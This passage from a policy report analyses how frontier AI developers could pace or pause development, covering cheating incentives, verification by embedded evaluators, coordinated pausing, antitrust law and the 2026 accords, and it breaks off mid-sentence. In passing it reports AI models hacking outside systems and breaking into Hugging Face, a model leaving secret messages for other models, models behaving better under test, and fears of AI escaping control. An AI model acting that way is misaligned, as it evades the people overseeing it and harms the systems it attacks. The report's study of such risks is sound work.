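Punishment deters cheating only if there will be time to carry it out. Suppose the race has a 20 percent chance of ending each month, perhaps because somebody builds AGI, and that no punishment is possible once it ends. The value of δ then falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and cheating must be discovered within two months for punishment to deter it (0.72^2 is 0.52, and 0.72^3 is 0.37). If the monthly chance is above about 44 percent, even discovery within one month is too late.

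Patience doesn't help much if the race could end soon. A company that discounted the future by only 10 percent a year would keep the agreement even if cheating took six and a half years to discover, provided the race never ended. If the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each month, that limit would fall to just under three months. So an agreement that works well today could fail shortly before AGI, when it matters most. Askell and colleagues similarly think very rapid progress would make responsible development more like a game that companies play only once. These limits are probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that cheating doesn't make a company more likely to build AGI first.

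Danger has the opposite effect if it comes from the cheating itself. In one version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their progress until they deploy a new system. When the danger from racing is moderate, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay between progress and deployment is short. When the danger is high enough, they can sustain pacing however long the delay, because a firm that raced in secret would risk its own survival. In the earlier example, safety research moves at half the top speed. If the danger is constant above the safe level and the discount rate is 3, raising the danger from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long, and above 1 there is no limit.

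The approach of AGI could strengthen an agreement among developers that fear what they are building, but it would weaken one among developers that mainly expect whoever builds AGI first to be beyond punishment.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a pause can weaken even while AI capabilities stand still. In the paper's scenario, two countries stop developing AI when one is six months ahead, but both keep acquiring chips, so a secret programme runs faster the later it starts. The country behind needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at once, 8.6 if it waits a year and 5.7 if it waits two years, which leaves inspectors less time to catch it the longer the pause lasts.

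In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 by keeping the agreement, 3.2 by cheating successfully and 1 in an open race. Cheating gains a country nothing on average if the chance of getting caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or 32 percent. The same formula gave 50 percent in the repeated game because the payoffs were different. A 32 percent chance of detection may deter a government that calculates carefully, but one that cheats anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

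Keeping the chance at 32 percent takes more intensive monitoring as the time available shrinks. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and if the cost doubles, the agreement never works. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the limit falls to 10.9 months.

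Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The more useful result is that an agreement is harder to sustain between similar rivals. If the country behind has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and at the same monitoring cost the agreement fails from the start. The leading AI companies are closer together than that. Gan finds that an agreement between equals can hold only if a cheater would need a long lead before it could do anything decisive. That may well be true of AI companies today, since nobody has shown how a few months' lead would let one of them dominate the others.

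In this model, the time to catch up shrinks only because computing power grows. An agreement that also stopped each side from adding chips for research would avoid the problem, though it would cost companies much more.

### How developers could check on each other

An annual audit is of little use if a breach must be discovered within two months. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to pace development. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and study both the finished models and how the company trains them.

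Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI for signs of deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. A misaligned model could do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it. Much also depends on company procedures that a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether monitors cover every use of it. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

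Evaluators can inspect only the computers they know about. Counting chips and auditing data centres could help find the rest, because training a frontier model takes a great many chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a system in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. Monitoring devices check that nobody uses the chips for a banned run and guard against tampering. If catastrophically dangerous models already existed, inspectors would also have to control who ran them. They could look for forbidden uses or allow chips to run only approved models, and they would have to watch even small groups of chips.

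Reports of training runs are useful if inspectors can check them against the company's hardware. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 9 million chip-days of work in 90 days. If its reports on training, research and customer service account for only 8 million, the missing million could run every chip for ten days. Inspectors could then ask for records of the missing chip-days. A company could still hide a training run by describing it as customer service, so somebody would need to check a sample of the work itself.

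Anthropic expects an agreement among developers to be harder to maintain than nuclear arms control. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the chips have many innocent uses, and a developer that carries on while the others pause could take the lead.

Better algorithms also weaken limits on computing power, because they let a developer do more with the chips it is allowed to use. If they halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, a limit left unchanged for two years would end up permitting models that had once required four times the limit. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) therefore lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research itself, including reviews of training code, search warrants, ordinary intelligence gathering and whistleblowers, but cautions that some aren't ready to use and others may prove undesirable.

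Whistleblowers could expose a secret project even if it ran on computers that inspectors didn't know about. Suppose ten employees know about the project, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it in any month. If they decide independently, the chance that someone reports it within two months is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. If only three people know, the chance is 26 percent. As AI takes over more of the research, a company will need fewer people to run a secret project, so whistleblowing may become less reliable at the same time as agreements need faster detection.

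Legal protection could offset some of this by making each person more likely to speak up. If each of the three had a 10 percent chance of reporting in any given month, the chance of a report within two months would rise to 47 percent. Protection would have to cover money as well as jobs, because few employees would give up their unvested shares, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic.

### What evaluators need from the companies

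Evaluators can reassure a company's rivals only if the rivals believe them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
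2. Each company admits several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them make their disagreements known.
3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak freely to the company's board. They can also publish their evidence, with only temporary redactions to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy and security.
4. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, for instance with lawsuits, and the evaluators' funding doesn't depend on pleasing them.
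5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior staff who do similar work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They can also talk to employees one to one.

These conditions would make an evaluator's report much more credible. But they were written for assessing risk, and an agreement between rivals also requires speed. A dispute over redactions could easily last longer than two months. Members could avoid this delay by letting evaluators notify the other members of a violation immediately and publish the details later.

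Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI signed its first agreements with outside evaluators in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that they provide less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

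### Pausing when a model fails a test

Developers could agree in advance to stop when tests reveal a specific danger. Felstead describes a scheme of this kind, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 under the name "coordinated pausing". It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and doesn't publish related research.
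3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work once they reach certain safety thresholds.

The third step reduces what a developer loses by being honest. A developer that stops alone for two months loses two months to its rivals, which gives it a reason to test less rigorously or explain away a bad result. If everyone working on similar models stops too, it loses no time to them.

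In the voluntary version, developers promise nothing and only public pressure makes them pause. There is good reason to doubt this would work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks to humanity, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that none could be confident the others would follow, and that each may consider itself more careful than its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some of their work, but neither company's restraint led the other to stop.

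In the contractual version, developers promise one another that they will hire an outside tester, report any failure, and pause when another developer's model fails. Each can then hold the others to the contract. But developers may choose different testers, and a company could look for a lenient one. They also have to notify one another of failures, which could reveal to rivals what they are working on.

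Using one auditor for every developer would reduce both problems. Each developer would sign a separate contract under which the auditor tests all its frontier models. The auditor would tell every developer to pause if any company's model failed. It could apply the same standard to everyone and would not need to pass on trade secrets. The disadvantage is relying on one organisation. If the auditor misses a danger, every developer misses it, and a false alarm stops the whole industry.

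The versions that bind developers more tightly also carry more legal risk in the United States, unless a law requires the pause.

None of the versions would detect a developer that trained a model in secret and never submitted it for testing. Coordinated pausing therefore needs the checks on chips, research and staff as well. It also needs a clear definition of a "similar" model. Without one, a developer told to stop could argue that its model used a different method, and the others could not tell an honest disagreement from cheating.

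### What triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides

Anthropic states that a credible pause has to specify all three. Developers choosing a trigger must compromise between what is easy to measure and what is dangerous. Inspectors can check a limit on computing power without judging the model, but a better algorithm can make a training run below the limit dangerous. A capability test measures the danger more directly, but it can come too late, since the model must exist before anyone can test it. An agreement could use both, with a computing limit that requires early inspection and a capability test that stops the work.

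Amodei's proposal for pacing is less definite. Companies could keep training but would take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Companies would give up less than in a pause, so pacing would be easier to accept, but it would be harder to verify. During a complete pause any large training run is a violation, whereas under pacing somebody has to judge whether a run started too soon.

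A pause could end on a fixed date or when developers meet a safety standard. In Gan's model, a fixed date removes the reason to cheat if it comes soon enough. A country that needs 12 months to catch up gains no lead by cheating during a six-month pause, because the leader restarts before it can catch up. Extending the pause is harder, because a programme that began secretly in the first six months would already have done half the work. The two sides would need a thorough inspection before each extension.

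In a repeated game, a known end date makes cheating harder to deter, which is a reason not to end the pause on a fixed date. If cheating brings an immediate gain, a company can cheat near the end, when the others will find out too late to punish it within the pause. They could still deter it by threatening to refuse any later agreement. If the pause instead lasted until developers met a safety standard, no company would know in advance when it would end, but developers might never agree that they had met the standard. One compromise would be to set a date on which the pause ends unless an independent body finds that the standard hasn't been met.

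That body would have to be separate from the developers. The leading developer may want a long pause because it preserves its lead, while a rival that is behind may want to resume as soon as it has a promising idea. If ending the pause required unanimity, any one developer could prolong it for its own benefit. A majority vote would let several weaker companies restrain the strongest. An auditor or a public agency has less stake in the result, though it would need the technical staff to challenge what the developers told it. It would also need to decide within weeks, because a long dispute over whether a developer has cheated gives the cheater more time.

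### The developer that stays outside

A developer outside the agreement benefits from the members' caution and can take their customers. It may also not believe in the danger. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026), for example, cites the Project's own research disputing that recursive self-improvement will produce an all-powerful AI. A developer that shares this view would see little reason to join.

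How long the members can wait before such a rival catches up depends on how much it copies from them. Gan's follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. It has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, compared with six months for a follower that relied only on its own research.

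The difference is larger if the members slow down without stopping. Suppose an outsider is three months behind, roughly where the best downloadable model was in December 2026, and advances at the members' normal speed without copying them. It would catch up in six months if the members went at half speed, and in 15 months if they went at 80 percent. But an outsider that mainly copies would slow down when they did. In Gan's example, the follower would move at only about 13 percent of the leader's speed once it had nothing to copy, so the members could slow down a great deal and stay ahead. The 81 percent follows from Gan's assumptions about how quickly the follower catches up. Nobody has measured the real figure, and a sensible pace for the members depends heavily on it.

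Members can make copying harder by guarding their model weights and keeping some research private, as coordinated pausing requires for research related to a failed model. A rule like the one on solder would also help if it kept AI systems that hadn't passed the agreed tests out of important markets. The outsider would then gain fewer customers by racing, although it could still use its AI for its own research.

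The agreement could also let members speed up when an outsider gets too close. This would make joining less risky, but it would allow one careless outsider to end the pause for everyone. A narrower clause would let members go only as fast as they needed to stay ahead and would keep their safety checks in force.

Waiting too long could be dangerous. In Gan's simulations, some rules that made the leader's AI safer increased the total risk of catastrophe, because they slowed the leader late in the race, letting the less careful follower catch up when both had very powerful systems. Anthropic shares this worry but expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. An agreement would need to include every company close enough to overtake its members before the pause ended, but not every AI company.

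## Does competition law let developers slow down or merge?

An agreement to slow down would work best if it covered every company at the frontier, but that kind of agreement is also the most suspect under American competition law, usually called antitrust law. The law is based on the assumption that customers gain when companies compete, and an agreement to slow down would limit that competition. Courts have not yet decided whether AI developers may make such an agreement.

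### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

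A coordinated pause takes the form of an agreement among rivals to develop and release less. Felstead, a legal researcher, therefore warns that a court might classify it as a restriction of output, which would make the developers' safety motives irrelevant.

Courts make exceptions to the per se rule. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams can't play without agreeing on some rules, though it still struck down the broadcasting limits. AI companies can sell models without agreeing to pause, so this precedent doesn't help them much. They might do better to argue that judges have no experience of such pauses, which Felstead lists as another ground for avoiding the per se rule.

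Developers could also break the law with side agreements that sound responsible. Two companies might set a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research, which would be price fixing. Or one might take business customers and the other consumers to avoid duplicating work, which would be dividing the market. Joint testing and sharing accident reports are much less risky, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, expects most of this work to survive a legal challenge. Fear of a lawsuit can still discourage it. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones, and Felstead suggests that antitrust worries may have been the reason.

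### How the design of a pause changes the risk

| Kind of pause | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires it | No | Almost none |
| Each developer pauses by its own choice | No | Low |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | Arguably, through the auditor | Medium |
| Developers sign a contract with one another | Yes | High |

The legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment. Developers can trust a pause if it comes with written promises, a duty to report failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also prove to a court that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding is harder to prove, but developers couldn't rely on it.

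A company that slows down alone is fairly safe because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Similar behaviour by several companies isn't enough, even if each is watching the others. The law is less clear when a company announces that it would slow down if its rivals did, as Anthropic has. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice, accused a publisher of newspaper coupons of inviting its only major rival to collude. The publisher had told investors on a conference call that it would end a price war if the rival cooperated. The case suggests that such announcements carry some legal risk, but it doesn't establish that they are illegal, because it concerned prices and ended in a settlement.

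Developers that use a shared auditor make no direct promises to one another, and they stop work based on objective tests. But one company's failed test still halts another company's work, and having separate contracts doesn't always protect companies under competition law. In 2015 an appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, even though each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

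OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, and to start assisting it, has the same problem. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the rival's consent to start assisting. Felstead thinks the resulting deal could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

### Why safety may be no defence

Developers that persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason could still lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so a court could not accept that competition was too dangerous for one profession.

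AI developers can point to two differences from the engineers' case. The engineers' ban covered simple and complicated projects alike, while a pause after a failed test covers only models with a known danger. An AI catastrophe would also mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the companies. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for this reason if the pause was monitored and depended on test results. However, the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' type of argument altogether, so a narrower ban would also have failed.

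A company's lawyers also have to consider the cost of defending a case they expect to win. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

### Would a merger be easier?

Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers mergers. It forbids a company from buying another if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. Large companies have to notify the government before they complete a deal, and the government can ask a court to block it.

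In guidelines issued in 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. They presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the total by more than 100, to a level above 1,800. If five AI developers had shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, the total would be 2,250. Merging the largest two would raise it by 1,500, and merging even the smallest two would raise it by 300. The companies could try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by arguing that free downloadable models keep the market competitive.

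Developers would have trouble defending a merger on safety grounds. In a 1963 case about two Philadelphia banks, the Supreme Court held that a merger that substantially lessens competition is illegal even if it does more good than harm overall. A developer on the verge of bankruptcy would find it easier to merge, since the law makes some allowance for failing companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which discussed a merger in 2023, are now level at the frontier, so a merger between them would be about the hardest to defend.

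If a merger did go through, the new company could slow down as much as it liked, because Section 1 doesn't apply to decisions within one company. Two separate companies are forbidden to agree to the same slowdown. Developers that want to slow down therefore have a reason to prefer a merger, if they can get it approved, even though it is the arrangement that concentrates power most.

Buying part of a rival, which would reduce the motive to race, can also violate Section 7. The law exempts shares bought purely as an investment, but an owner that used its votes to slow the rival down would lose the exemption.

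### The lawsuit of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his call for pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions worth less. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

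The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on executives' public statements. According to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses and describes the pact as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public support that same day as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and a day later his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

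The complaint doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. As Huamani explains, the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Yet they use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence against him, so a company can strengthen the case against itself by asking whether it may cooperate.

To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made a commitment, and supporting an idea on social media is weak evidence of one. They will also have to show harm, but developers have kept releasing better models, and Anthropic has since cut the price of its best one. OpenAI's admission that it was working with its rivals is more useful to the plaintiffs, though joint safety work need not involve slowing down.

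The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination. If the slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 percent less to 50 million people, they would lose $600 million over a year, and the companies would owe $1.8 billion in tripled damages. Anthropic alone took in more than nine times that amount in the third quarter of 2026, so the order could affect the companies more than the damages. The press had reported no ruling by early December.

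### Guidance, a waiver or a legal duty

The government could reduce the uncertainty without a new law. The FTC and the Justice Department issued joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

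Restoring the old text would not protect the frontier developers if they all worked together, because they would fail both of its tests. It protected partners with at most 20 percent of a market between them, or joint research that had at least three independent competitors.

A developer can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review. The department may answer that it doesn't intend to sue, answer that it will, or decline to say. Felstead suspects that the risk of getting no clear answer has deterred developers. Even a favourable answer can change later, and neither it nor new guidelines would stop customers from suing, as they did in September.

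Amodei's narrow waiver would have the same weakness if it came only from an agency. Congress could pass one that also bound private plaintiffs. It did so in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. But Amodei asked for a waiver to protect "certain kinds of safety conversations", which would not cover an agreement to slow down.

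Two existing laws come closer:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees joint research the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.
- Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, which may then protect them from antitrust claims.

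Miller, a practising lawyer, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. That seems right for testing and research, but a binding pause is much harder to reconcile with existing law.

The cleanest remedy is a statute that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, so they could coordinate closely without breaking Section 1. The statute would also answer the objection in the engineers' case, because Congress itself would have decided that safety should sometimes come before competition. Felstead considers this remedy the least likely in the near term.

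### Could a waiver shelter ordinary collusion?

Companies in a cartel earn more by jointly restraining themselves than by competing, but each could gain by breaking the agreement. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, and its payoff table leaves out the customers. So even if all developers would benefit from slowing down, the public might not. A pause could save the leading companies billions of dollars in training costs and preserve their positions even if it prevented no danger.

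Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Officials are suspicious too. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The request went far beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, which made the suspicion more reasonable.

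A well-drafted exemption could exclude any discussion of prices or customers, expire unless renewed, and apply only after an independent tester had found a specific danger. These limits would make it harder to disguise a cartel. But the exemption would then not cover slowing down as a general precaution, before a tester had found such a danger, which is much of what pacing means.

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety against competition after the engineers' case, and wanted guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A third preferred regulation before release,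 arguing that developers had shown they lack the right incentives. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, so the answers are informed opinions but don't show how common each view is among antitrust lawyers.

### The European Union

European law is no more permissive of a private pause. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that limit "technical development", among others. But it allows an agreement that promotes progress, shares the benefit with consumers, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pact among all the frontier developers would have difficulty meeting the last condition.

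Competition law allows joint research more readily. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many research partnerships, on the reasoning (quoted by Felstead) that partners with complementary skills are most likely to produce progress. But competitors generally lose the automatic exemption if they have more than 25 percent of the market between them or agree to limit output.

The EU requires more safety work by law than the United States does. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, so developers don't need an agreement with their rivals to take those steps. An American antitrust waiver would not protect them from the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue for an illegal agreement.

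## What have the leading developers agreed to so far?

Since July 2026, the leading developers have called for a slower pace, made loose promises to governments and taken a few precautions of their own. In almost every case, each company decides for itself how to keep its promises. The developers have not signed a binding agreement to slow down, which competition law might forbid.

### Calls to slow down

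Employees acted first, in a July 2026 statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies warned that these companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

They asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they asked nothing of their own employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment, writing that companies should start designing these tools before the government got involved.

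Schulman signed partly to help make it common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge would help in a stag hunt. But the signatories gave up very little by signing, so the signatures are weak evidence of what the companies would do if slowing down lost them customers.

Amodei went further in his essay of September 12. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. Slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. By 2026, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

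1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second needs rivals and, for legal reasons, government support.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon publicly supported the idea of pacing. Altman added a promise that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Their support left open how much to slow down, who would measure it, and what would happen to a company that sped up again. Amodei didn't attach numbers to his proposal until November, so in September his rivals had no particular speed to accept.

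### The White House accord

On September 29, six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as President Trump, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

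Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a state dinner only the week before, which left little time to negotiate anything detailed. The companies made four commitments without dates. They agreed on dates in December with a government task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

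| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Technical safety controls | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team to monitor model safety | Form it by December 31 |
| An external auditor | Hire one by December 31 |
| An independent board committee to review compliance | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31 |

The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and still have no findings a year later.

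According to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks's view has some merit, because the companies know their own systems best and the task force got dates from them in about nine weeks, much faster than Congress usually passes a law.

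But an internal safety team is useful only if managers listen to it. As Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company could also meet every deadline in the table and still race, because the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone trains or deploys models. For the same reason, it carries little of the antitrust risk of a pause. The head of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, is even a vice chair of the task force.

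### The Paris Call

France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

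Shared alerts could be the most useful part of the Paris Call for rival developers. If one developer's model starts leaving secret messages for other models, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in, the others would know what to look for with an early warning. But neither the United States nor China signed the Call. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord, Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. No Chinese company signed the accord, and no single document covers all the frontier developers.

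### OpenAI's outside assessors

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz and the assessors' own announcements give the details:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
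| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | A second study, of OpenAI's monitors, is agreed only provisionally |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

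These assessors can see much more than outsiders usually do, including training data, unfinished models and records from OpenAI's monitors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what limits it worked under. Readers of Apollo's reports should therefore be able to tell a clean result from one that Apollo could not check.

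Apollo's access to OpenAI has considerable limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be some of the best evidence of whether managers skip precautions to save time.

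Transluce gives the clearest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, where it states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, can ask for redactions, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

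OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This reply is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it does not adequately defend Altman's promise. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's September pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, Nightingale's researchers were warning that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

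Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might sell itself to a client has a reason to keep that client happy, though refusing so much money suggests Goodfire values its independence.

Rivals would learn little from any of these studies about whether OpenAI was slowing down, because the assessors are checking alignment and safeguards, not pace. Rivals would learn more about pace from METR's earlier study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models.

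### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a company couldn't use a significantly better model to improve later ones. He suggested 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

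Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much shorter version of this. Constantin reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. One day earlier, Google DeepMind had attributed the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that AI will escape Anthropic's control after six more generations of Claude, in which case six waits of 14 days would postpone the escape by 84 days. He compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

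Even 84 days is generous, as Häggström realises, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. In practice Anthropic's researchers can go on using the previous model. If the new model would make research *f* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs only *w*(1 − 1/*f*) days of progress. Over six generations the delay would be:

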